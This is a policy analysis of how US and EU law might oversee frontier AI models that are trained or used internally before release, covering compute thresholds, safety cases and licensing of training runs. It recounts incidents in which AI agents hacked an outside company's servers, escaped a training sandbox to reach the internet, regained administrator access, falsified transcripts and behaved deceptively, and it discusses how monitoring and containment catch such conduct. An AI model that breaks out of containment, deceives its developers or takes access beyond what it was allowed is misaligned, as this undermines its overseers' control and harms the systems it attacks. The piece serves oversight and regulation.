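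|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July (OpenAI) | No, for the research model behind most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial product, but the test copies ran without its filters | Unlikely. It might have drawn attention to a model built for persistence and teamwork | Only if the rule counted tests as use | Very probably. Staff had seen warnings since late May |
| German wiki and other sites, from May (OpenAI) | Probably not. The agents were doing set tasks in OpenAI's own environment | Unlikely. OpenAI believed that the agents could only read | Only if the rule counted set tasks as use | Yes. A reporting duty could have told the public before outsiders did |
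| Three organisations, from April (Anthropic) | No, for the research model. For the other two, a release rule would govern the product and not the test | No. Anthropic and Irregular both thought they had sealed the environment | Only if the rule counted tests, including those on a contractor's systems | Yes. Anthropic found all three within about a day of looking |
| Training run, 20 September (OpenAI) | No. The model was still in training | Perhaps, if officials had tested the network themselves | No. The model was in training, not at work for staff | Monitoring caught it in 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed |

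Requiring approval for internal use would help less here than the arguments for it suggest. An authority deciding whether staff may use a model would want to see test results first, so the tests would happen before approval. A rule that requires testing before release has the same gap, and it also increases the number of dangerous tests. An approval rule would have covered the small number of OpenAI staff who used the July research model for their own research, but the attack came from the test. A rule aimed at such cases would therefore have to cover any run in which a model can act on a computer. OpenAI's own pause in September was this broad, covering "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)". Approval of internal use may still be worth having for other dangers, since OpenAI separately had to pause a model already in internal use because of misaligned actions.

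An application filed before training would have repeated OpenAI's mistaken understanding of the environment. Officials could have made approval conditional on an independent attempt to break out, which might have exposed the weakness in either OpenAI case, but that would have tested the company's network more than the model. The size of the run is also a poor guide. OpenAI says only that the July research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. On 19 July another internal model regained administrator access to OpenAI's systems, using material that earlier agents had left behind. It belonged to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, but differed in its later training, so officials who reviewed only pretraining would have missed the difference.

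Monitoring and reporting work best, though not as well as OpenAI's account implies. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but a tool alerted staff two weeks before the breach, and they let the test continue.

A law requiring incident reports might have alerted an authority before the attack, depending on its deadline and on which event started the clock. OpenAI discovered on 5 July that its agents had taken over an internal service. With a three-day deadline, the report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the break-in. With a fifteen-day deadline, it would have been due on 20 July, when the attack was over. If the clock had started when staff noticed the internet access in late May, even a report with the fifteen-day deadline would have arrived a month before the attack.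 An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access to the company's records, might not have needed a report. In early December 2026 Congress was still only considering proposals to make incident reporting mandatory, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

The official who received such a report would still have had to understand it and act on it, while knowing less about the system than the on-call staff who decided in June that nothing needed to stop. In September the company knew about the problem almost at once, but then lost two and a half hours because the automatic stop was broken and it was unsure whether to intervene. A regulator could have ended that uncertainty with an order, but only if someone had called the regulator in time.

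## Which current rules reach models that are never released

As of early December 2026, no law in force in the United States or the European Union requires a company to get government permission before training a frontier model or using one internally. Some laws do apply to unreleased models. California requires large developers to report on the risks of internal use, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. The EU's AI Act probably covers some unreleased models, though lawyers disagree about which. US federal policy is voluntary, and two Senate bills that would have gone further would have applied their checks at release.

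| Rule | Status | Does it cover internal use? | What triggers it | Approval or reporting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | In force | Probably, where the model matters to a product or to people's rights | Sale in the EU, or first use of a system there for the company's own purposes | Reporting. The company itself judges whether the risk is acceptable |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes | "Extensive" internal use for one duty, the calendar or an incident for others | Reporting |
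| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Yes | As in California, plus any work on a frontier model in the state | Reporting, and registration of the company |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Yes, through the company's safety framework | Being a large developer, or an incident | Reporting and independent audit |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force | Only if the developer volunteers | A planned release to selected partners | Neither. Voluntary government testing |
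| White House Accord | Signed September 2026 | Largely, on its wording | The company's own promise | Neither. Voluntary controls and audits |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Not law | Partly. Officials could ask for material, but the ban would not apply | Release outside the developer's custody | A condition on release |
| AI Safety Board bill | Blocked in the Senate in September 2026 | No | A planned release | 45 days of access before release |

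### Laws built for products

Kwon and Casper compared four of these measures in January 2026 and found three gaps. The four were the AI Act with its Code, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Risk Evaluation Act. Kwon and Casper trace the weaknesses to product regulation, which assumes that a company finishes developing something before using it and that the danger starts when it reaches customers.

The first is unclear scope. A law may exempt research without specifying where research ends, or define "deploy" as giving a model to someone else. It may also let the company set the threshold at which its own duties begin.

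Compliance checks happen at fixed moments, while internal systems keep changing. Customers want a stable version of a product, but a company's own staff can retrain a model whenever they like. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be able to do much more, yet the company may have reported nothing because it judged each change too small to report. A company can also turn one assessed model into several variants, each adapted to a different job.

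The remaining gap is that regulators can't see inside, so they may not know whom to ask or what to ask for.

Kwon and Casper overstate this last problem in one respect. Few companies can train a frontier model, and officials know which ones they are, so an agency could write to all of them, but it has no list of the models inside each company or the work they do. Internal models also leave more traces than the paper suggests. For example, Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's agents in July because they had broken into its servers. However, that kind of evidence arrives after something has gone wrong, which is also Kwon and Casper's complaint about incident reports.

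### The EU AI Act

The AI Act treats general-purpose models separately from AI systems. A system is what people operate, and it consists of a model plus the software, tools and connections that make it useful. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to a company that places either one on the EU market. It also applies to a company that "puts into service" a system, but the article has no matching phrase for models.

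Under the EU AI Act, putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", as Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. That would seem to cover a developer that gave its staff in Paris an unreleased coding agent. The argument for covering the model inside the agent also relies on Recital 97, an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret the Act. It treats a model as placed on the market once its maker builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act covers most general-purpose models in serious internal use, because staff rarely work with a model on its own.

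That conclusion looks too broad. SAIG, a website on the Act's obligations, cites the same recital to say that a model is in principle out of scope if it serves purely internal processes and has no consequences for third parties or for people's rights. Similarly, the European Commission's *General FAQ* applies the duties to internal processes only if they are essential to a product or service for others, or affect people's rights in the Union.

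*Are You a GPAI Model Provider?*, by the law firm Weil, gives two examples of how the EU AI Act treats models used only inside a company. The Act covers a model that a financial company's staff use to prepare investment recommendations, even though clients never use it themselves, because the model is essential to the service and affects clients. The Act does not cover a model that helps employees draft internal reports. These examples follow Commission guidelines that are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

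An AI company's own coding model is more like the investment adviser than the report writer. Kwon and Casper cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. A model that writes most of a product would be hard to call inessential to it. A model that a few researchers use to explore ideas would be easier to exclude.

One of the Act's two research exemptions, Article 2(6), excludes systems and models that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper read this narrowly, as covering things like a deliberately flawed model that a safety team builds to study, but not a model that speeds up work on commercial products. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) raises the question of whether the exemption covers OpenAI's internal research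 model, which had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could say that the model existed only for research, but because of the word "sole", that defence would fail if the model had also helped to build something for sale.

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Apollo Research, where Pistillo works, takes this to mean activity before any deployment, internal or external, so pretraining and later training to improve the model fall outside the Act. Most of the 2026 incidents happened in tests or training, so a company could argue that the Act did not apply unless its staff were already using the model for their work.

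Geography may matter even more, because the EU AI Act refers to "own use in the Union" and the leading American developers do much of their work in California. Pistillo considers whether the Act could reach a foreign company on a separate ground, Article 2(1)(c), because people in the EU use its system's output. He calls the coverage of internal deployment an open question.

The rules apply differently if a company sells the model in Europe. According to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), the Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pretraining run and applies the duties from then on. A model intended for European customers can therefore carry obligations while it is still in training, though an identical one intended only for internal use may carry none.

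The details are in the Code of Practice, which companies can sign as a way of complying with European law. Signatories promise to assess the most serious risks throughout a model's life, and to go ahead with its development, sale or use only if they find those risks acceptable. This is the nearest thing in European law to an approval requirement for internal use, but the company itself defines what counts as acceptable and decides whether the model meets that definition.

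Parts of the Code are closely relevant to internal AI research. Its list of sources of serious risk includes a model's ability to automate AI research. Signatories describe in a Model Report how they use the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and which other AI systems they plan to use to improve it over the next six months. They must also update the report if the model gains new tools or much more computing power to run on, which partly addresses the concern about fixed assessment dates. But as Kwon and Casper note, the report is due only when a company places a model on the market. For a model used only internally, the Commission's AI Office would see mainly the company's general safety framework, and would learn about the particular model if a serious incident occurred. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, according to ComplianceHub.

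### California, New York and Illinois

Unlike the AI Act, California's SB 53 explicitly mentions internal use. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must review those assessments when they decide to release a model or to use it "extensively" inside the company. Every quarter they send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their assessments of internal use. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the report must note whether the incident involved internal use.

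SB 53 doesn't define "extensively". It could refer to how long staff have used a model, how many of them use it, or how much they rely on its output. Kwon and Casper treat this as a major gap, but by their account the word appears only in the duty to review risks before a decision. A company that read the word narrowly could put off that review, which is the part of the law that most resembles a gate, but it would still have to send the state its quarterly summaries and incident reports.

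That review can bind a company because developers are legally accountable for following their own frameworks. If a company promises in its framework that staff will not use a model until it has passed certain tests, it can be penalized for breaking that promise. However, the company can write a weaker promise or change an existing one, and it has 30 days to publish a material change.

The public sees little of this. Legislators dropped an earlier requirement to publish risk assessments of internal models. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The state receives summaries without the test data behind them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that officials have no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The advocacy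 group also quotes Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the bill, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

SB 53's defenders answer that it was meant to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a multi-author report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions, since they have most of the expertise, while giving public bodies the means to verify their claims. Defenders argue that premature rules might entrench bad policy, and that the summaries should help legislators write better ones. The report accepts that California needs stronger arrangements for outside evaluation and has yet to address recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors. So the means of verification are still mostly missing for internal use, which outsiders are least able to check.

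New York's RAISE Act repeats much of SB 53, including the undefined term "extensively", but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It also requires large developers to register with the state before they develop, release or operate a frontier model there, and to renew every two years. The state opened its registration portal in November, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, and a new office called DIGIT will enforce the law. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

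Officials will learn from registration who the developers are, but not which models they run. The filings cover a company's ownership and business details, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The law also applies only to models that a company develops, releases or operates at least partly in New York, which gives developers a reason to keep sensitive internal work out of the state.

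In January, Kwon and Casper found no independent way of checking what companies told New York. That criticism may soon be out of date, because the governor has since launched a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review the frameworks. But testing an unreleased model is much harder than reviewing a document, and the centre's value for overseeing internal use will depend on whether companies give it access.

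Illinois's SB 315 goes further on checking compliance by requiring large developers to hire independent auditors, whom the state does not license. Tam's *United States*, a survey of American frontier AI rules, dates the first annual audits to 2028. Before the bill became law, the Future of Privacy Forum found that its framework duties closely matched those in the other two states, so an auditor should be able to examine a company's rules for internal use as well as for release. A system could still change during the long intervals between annual audits.

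A short reporting deadline helps only if the event counts as reportable. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, the state laws generally cover events that cause actual harm, such as a death, an injury or property loss, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. The 2026 incidents involved stolen data and hijacked machines rather than injuries. Whether a company had to report them might therefore depend on whether its agents had deceived it or had merely found a security hole in the network. The company itself would make that judgment first.

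None of the three states limits what a model may do inside a company. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, criticizes the lack of specific legal constraints on what developers do with AI systems built by other AI systems. It still opposes standards for now, arguing that policymakers are unlikely to design them well. That is a reasonable objection to detailed technical rules, but a weaker objection to a duty to tell officials which systems exist.

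### Voluntary federal policy

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary arrangement for testing models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test. A developer may ask about a model still under development, so the government could learn of it well before its release. But the testing period is up to 30 days before the developer plans to give the model to "trusted partners", a group the government helps choose, so the period has no set dates if the developer plans no such release.

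The order's bar on mandatory licensing covers the development, publication, release and distribution of models. It does not mention internal use, but the order gives agencies no authority over internal use, so the omission does not let them require licenses for it. Congress could still pass a licensing law.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if officials draw the criteria too narrowly. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* adds that developers who opt out face no legal penalty, and that the signed order cut the proposed review from 90 days to 30. Outsiders have had trouble judging how the arrangement works. On 9 September, a coalition letter posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) was still urging the president to publish the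 arrangement, which had been due more than a month earlier.

*A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy) argues that a scheme like this becomes compulsory in practice. The test is classified, so a company must take part to learn whether its model qualifies, and early access for favoured partners is commercially valuable. Officials also had other ways to apply pressure. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, though *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) says the restriction was lifted within weeks. Reddy's argument is strongest for companies that want to sell, because a developer that keeps its best model for its own researchers does not lose partners or delay a launch by staying out.

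President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It covers more of what companies do internally. The companies promised to monitor their models "during training and deployment", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. They also promised to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which describes what happened in July. An internal team, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board would check the controls.

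The Accord explicitly covers training, which the AI Act may not. It is less certain that "deployment" includes use by a company's own staff, though a ban on unintended hacking would make little sense if it applied only to models released to customers. But the Accord is a promise, and Mascellino's (2026) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that it imposes no new regulatory requirements. Each company picks its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text sets no common testing method. The signatories accepted that it might later make sense to turn the Accord's steps into law.

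In the weeks after the June order, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would do something similar and could also displace the state laws. Large developers would hire licensed private assessors, an idea the draft shares with the FRONTIER Act, and would have a confidential channel for reporting catastrophic risks from their own use of their models. For three years, states could not enforce laws that specifically regulate model development.

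The Future of Privacy Forum expects that ban to affect the California, New York and Illinois laws most. State rules on internal use would be hard to classify, because the draft exempts laws about what happens after deployment, including use, but a company may use an unreleased model every day without deploying it in that sense.

### Two Senate bills that stop at release

Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, shows how a strict rule can miss those uses. It would forbid developers to deploy an advanced model unless they had complied with a new testing programme at the Department of Energy. The programme would test for scheming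 and loss of control, but these dangers can arise long before a customer is involved.

Kwon and Casper trace the problem to the bill's definitions. The bill covers anyone developing advanced AI "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", which could include a company that builds a model only to automate its own research. Such a company would have to answer the department's requests for material. But the bill defines "deploy" as releasing a model or giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer", so the ban would never apply to a model that stayed inside the company. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could ignore a request about an internal system for years without facing the ban.

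If the bill passed, the department could still ask every known developer for its internal models, and most would probably find an open refusal embarrassing. That would give officials more access than SB 53 does, since California receives only summaries. They still could not prevent internal use while they examined the models.

The AI Safety Board bill, which the Senate blocked in September 2026, also tied its check to release. It would have provided 45 days of access to a model beforehand, 50% longer than the maximum under the executive order. It would not have covered the months in which a company's staff might already be using the model, or any model the company did not plan to release.

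Kwon and Casper suggest one fix that keeps release as the point of control. A regulator could bar a company from releasing any model until it showed that its internal systems complied. That would put pressure on a developer that depends on selling access to its models, but much less on one that expected to earn more by using its best system only internally.

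## Approval before a large training run

No American or EU law requires approval before a training run, though some have been drafted. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a model bill that would have required companies to get a permit from a new federal agency before training the most powerful systems. The bill never got past the draft stage. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), co-written by someone who worked at the Center, examined how a developer could justify a decision to train a model as well as to deploy it.

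The idea came back in September 2026, when OpenAI published guidelines on how to argue that a training run is safe and Sanders and Casar introduced their bill to pause advanced AI development. No one has yet run such an approval system for AI, so some of its steps exist only as proposals, and others have to be inferred from companies' own practices.

### Which runs the rule would cover

Before a run starts, nobody can measure what the model will be able to do, but the developer knows roughly how much computation it plans to use. That is why most proposals rely on a compute threshold. The count is a simple product:

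operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × training time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip reaches in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from one another. Suppose a developer has 100,000 accelerators (chips built for AI work), each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and runs them at 40% utilisation. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second and reach 10^26 operations after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

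A company can estimate each of these numbers in advance, and an official can compare them with purchase records and electricity use. Some of them are open to dispute. At 60% utilisation, the same cluster would cross the threshold in 19 days. Top speed also depends on the number format. Nvidia's H100 chip does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so an official who assumed the wrong format would get an estimate that is off by a factor of about two.

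The rule also has to cover developers that extend a run beyond their original plan. A developer that planned to stop at 9 × 10^25 operations would need no approval, but three more days on the example cluster would take the run past 10^26. The rule would have to require a filing as soon as the developer decided to continue, or set the filing threshold below the approval threshold.

### Why the threshold weakens

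Stix and colleagues start from a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations would take 10^26 / 3^t operations after t years. The table also includes the ninefold gain they suppose automated research might bring.

| Years later | Operations for the same ability, threefold gain | Time on the example cluster | Operations for the same ability, ninefold gain |
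|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29 days | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10 days | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3 days | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1 day | 1.4 × 10^23 |

A fixed computation threshold may work for years if the government wants to review the strongest models of the day, because leading developers keep spending more and will stay above it. If the government wants to review every model that could, say, help someone build a biological weapon, the threshold starts to fail almost at once. Two years after the first such model needed approval, a developer could train an equally capable one with a ninth of the computation and would not need approval.

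Officials could lower the threshold to keep up, but they would then have to review more developers each year. At 1.1 × 10^25 operations, the rule would apply to a company that ran 10,000 of the example chips for about a month. Many of the models it covered would be far behind the frontier.

It is also getting harder to define a single run. During reinforcement learning a model attempts each task many times, and a developer could count the computation spent on those attempts or only that spent on updating the parameters. A company could stop a run at 9 × 10^25 operations, save a checkpoint and call the rest a new run. California's SB 53 deals with this by adding up the computation used for the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

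Adding up all the compute used to train a model creates a different problem when a developer keeps training the same base model. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September after it did badly in alignment tests, but it hopes to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. If a base model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, every later run on it would start above the threshold, even an afternoon's fine-tuning. The law could ignore later runs below a set size, but the 2026 incidents suggest that size is a poor test of whether later training matters. A better rule might also require a filing when the developer gives the model new tools or trains it on a new kind of task.

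Distillation is even harder to handle. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student gains much of the teacher's skill with a fraction of the computation. The teacher would have needed approval, but the student might not, unless the law also counted the teacher's operations. That would work when one company owns both models, but a company that trains a student on a rival's public product may not know how large the teacher was.

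OpenAI wants national rules to be "capability-based" (Lehane 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Approval for a training run would have to depend on an earlier model's capabilities, since the new model doesn't exist yet. For example, if a developer's latest model had shown dangerous hacking skills in a test, the developer would need approval for its next run, whatever its size. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) already takes a similar approach. It requires safeguards during development for systems that reach the "Critical" level, and before deployment for those at the lower "High" level.

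Waiting for a test result is risky. OpenAI decided on 7 August 2026 that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, almost four weeks after the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most of those agents ran on a different model. A new developer would also have no earlier model to test. A law could avoid both problems by requiring approval based on either planned computation or demonstrated ability, though it would cover more runs.

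### What the developer would file

The application would begin with the number of operations planned, the location of the chips, the tasks for reinforcement learning, the tools the model may use and the number of copies that will work at once. The developer would then have to make a safety case, an argument that the run is safe. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but they are newer in AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) is an attempt to rethink how AI researchers have built them.

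A safety case normally supports a decision to deploy a system in a particular setting. For a training run, which has no customers, the setting is the data centre: the network, the software that confines the model, and the people on call when something goes wrong.

OpenAI described what such a case might contain in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its guidelines of 29 September. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups the proposals under three headings:

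- **Alignment.** The developer avoids rewarding a model for cheating. People and AI agents check the training tasks, and the scoring software penalises attempts to exploit the test environment. That software should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model scored on its reasoning may learn to hide its intentions. The developer also tracks whether the model can tell that it is being tested, with limits beyond which work must stop.
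- **Containment.** The developer uses checkpoints from its own training runs to attack the sandbox (the sealed software environment in which a model works), then closes the gaps they find. It does the same for any service the model could touch, such as a stored copy of the web.
- **Monitoring.** A live system looks for misaligned actions, alerts a person on call and can pause the run automatically. The developer keeps records of what agents did in storage that nobody can later alter.

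Most of this list addresses failures that had just happened, such as the agents' falsified transcripts in July and the escape of 20 September. This makes the list practical but ties it closely to those failures.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not pretraining, internal use or release. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. thezvi doubted that full implementation would be enough but thought it would be "miles ahead of where we are today".

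A company can hold itself to such guidelines without settling what counts as proof, but a licensing office would need a definition. OpenAI wants international standards to supply "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, which suggests those definitions don't exist yet. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, thezvi reports. If officials relied on that body's standards, the companies applying for approval would have helped write them.

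### Can anyone judge a model that doesn't exist yet?

The main objection to this kind of approval is that officials would have to judge a model before it exists. Failures can be hard to predict even in a finished model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained to work on long tasks. When a limited group of staff began using it, it failed in ways that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI suspended access. If tests on a working model can miss such failures, an official reading an application months earlier is unlikely to predict them.

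Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that a developer could make for a model's safety. The developer can argue that the model will be unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it from causing one, or that it could do serious harm but can be trusted not to. For very advanced systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have proved credible. Only the argument about control concerns things that already exist when the developer applies for approval to train. Supporters of approval have three replies to the objection, and each works better for some of these arguments than for others.

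One way to judge a model before training it is to forecast from smaller runs. A developer trains a series of models with, say, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 operations, measures how their errors fall as computation grows, and extends the curve to 10^26. This can work well. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had accurately predicted some aspects of the model's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the computation, but that some abilities were still hard to predict. Developers can't tell from a smooth fall in average error when a model will become able to break into a network.

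A model's behavior is harder to predict than its abilities. According to the Journal's account of an interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems, GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and more likely to go ahead without asking the user's permission. An official who had based a prediction on the earlier model would have expected the new one to behave better than it did. Small runs can also fail to show what happens at scale. The July attack grew out of a message board shared by about 1,200 agents, and a trial with a dozen agents might never have produced such a board.

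Small runs are still better than none. In August, OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. According to the company's *Path to Astra*, the large run started on 28 August. The agent that reached the internet on 20 September was in training at the time, possibly in a different run, so the smaller trials evidently hadn't secured all of OpenAI's training.

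Another reply is to approve the run in stages. The authority would allow training up to a set number of operations, review tests of a checkpoint, and then decide whether the run could continue. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that company policies already typically schedule tests during training, as well as before and after deployment. This reply meets the objection most directly because officials would have a model to examine.

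Reviews during the run could cause long delays, though. If the authority set stages at 10^25, 3 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations, the example cluster would reach them on about days 3, 9 and 29. If each of the two reviews during the run took two weeks, they would add four weeks to a four-week run, with 100,000 chips idle or switched to other work. To avoid this, officials could agree with the developer in advance on limits for the test results. The run would continue automatically if results stayed within the limits, and stop if they didn't.

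Early checkpoints can also look safer than they are. A model partway through pretraining knows a great deal but can't yet carry out long tasks, so testers would have to give a copy some reinforcement learning to see what it might do. The most useful stages would therefore come during reinforcement learning, when models learn to act and get around obstacles. But by then a model may recognise a test and behave better during it.

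The remaining reply is to judge the developer's containment instead of the model's character. Without making a forecast, an official can find out today whether a training network has a route to the internet, who can read the weights, and how long staff take to stop a run. OpenAI gives similar reasoning in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. It now believes frontier training should happen without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

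This is the most convincing of the three, but the attacks on the sandbox come from models the developer already has, and the sandbox has to hold a model that may be better at hacking. Attacks by new checkpoints narrow that gap but don't close it. Inspectors would also have to attack the system themselves, because OpenAI's safety case for the September run was wrong about the network.

Approval based on containment means that a model is unlikely to escape or leak during training. It doesn't settle what the finished model will be able to do or whether anyone should use it. A data centre's defences change less from run to run than the models do, so a permit for every run may be unnecessary. Regulators could instead give the training site a standing licence and inspect it repeatedly, which would catch much the same faults with fewer decisions. Approving individual runs makes most sense when a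 developer plans something its defences have never faced, such as a much larger run or a new kind of agent.

### Conditions, and what happens when plans change

An authority with doubts could approve a run with conditions. It might forbid live internet access, cap the total operations, require tests at specified checkpoints, or bar staff from using a checkpoint for other work until it has passed its tests. It could also place an evaluator in the company for the length of the run.

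Conditions work best when an outsider can check whether the company has met them. OpenAI set conditions for itself in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that an apparent breach of a critical security boundary is a false alarm. The requirement applies to reinforcement learning with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

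The 30-minute rule appears to have covered the September run, and if it did, OpenAI broke it by about two hours. Under a licence, this would have breached a legal condition, and the authority could have fined the company or suspended its approval. When the rule is a company's own, the same lapse leads to an internal review.

Conditions are a burden even when nothing goes wrong. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation it covers, and that meeting the stricter standards caused OpenAI significant costs and delays. A company that took the July incident seriously would presumably bear some of this burden anyway.

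Training plans change often. Engineers add tasks when a model learns slowly, replace a faulty scorer, or extend a run that is going well. Requiring a new permit for every change would in effect make the authority the project's manager, but if no change needed one, the approved plan would soon be out of date. The law would need to define the material changes that require new approval, such as exceeding the approved computation by more than a fifth, giving the model a new tool, or loosening a network restriction. The developer would record smaller changes and report them later.

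Some events should stop the run without anyone filing anything. Examples are an escape and a checkpoint that does far better than forecast on a hacking test, because the approval rested on the forecast. Deciding what can resume after an incident can be detailed work. After the July incident, OpenAI paused activities that could run code or use tools to reach the internet, then assessed each one before letting it resume. In mid-August, many were still waiting for safer environments. An outside authority would need a lot of skilled staff to do the same.

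### Refusals and appeals

A refusal would be most useful if the authority named the missing evidence. The developer could then run another small trial or repair its network and apply again, which would usually be quicker than a legal challenge.

If the dispute went to court, the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how US agencies make decisions, would probably govern it unless Congress wrote something different. A company can ask a federal court to set aside a final decision that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's powers, or to order the agency to act if it has delayed unreasonably. Judges normally consider only the evidence the agency had. A company that wins usually gets a new decision from the same agency instead of a permit. A court case can take many months, during which rivals would release several models. A quick appeal to a panel of technical experts outside the original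 review team would matter more in practice. The panel would have to meet in private because the file would describe the developer's methods and security weaknesses.

Appeals would push an authority that wanted to avoid losing in court toward approval. A refused company has a strong reason to challenge the decision, while members of the public who might object to an approval would rarely know that anyone had applied.

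The law must also specify what happens if officials miss their deadline. Under American drug regulation, a company can start a clinical trial 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the agency puts the trial on hold. A similar rule for AI would keep slow officials from halting research. It would also reduce the approval requirement to something close to a power to block training runs, with officials getting 30 days' notice before a run starts.

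### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar's bill would immediately halt development of the most advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had its rules and reviews in place.

The sponsors announced the bill on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) dates the introduction to 3 September, but Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that day that the full text was not yet out. The sponsors' release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, provides the bill's text and a section-by-section summary.

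Accounts differ on whether the permanent system would require approval before training. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) says companies would submit plans to the department before development and need its final approval before public deployment. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) says they would also need authorisation to develop a qualifying model. Under Roll Call's version, the step before training could amount to little more than registration, and models used only inside the company might avoid the final check.

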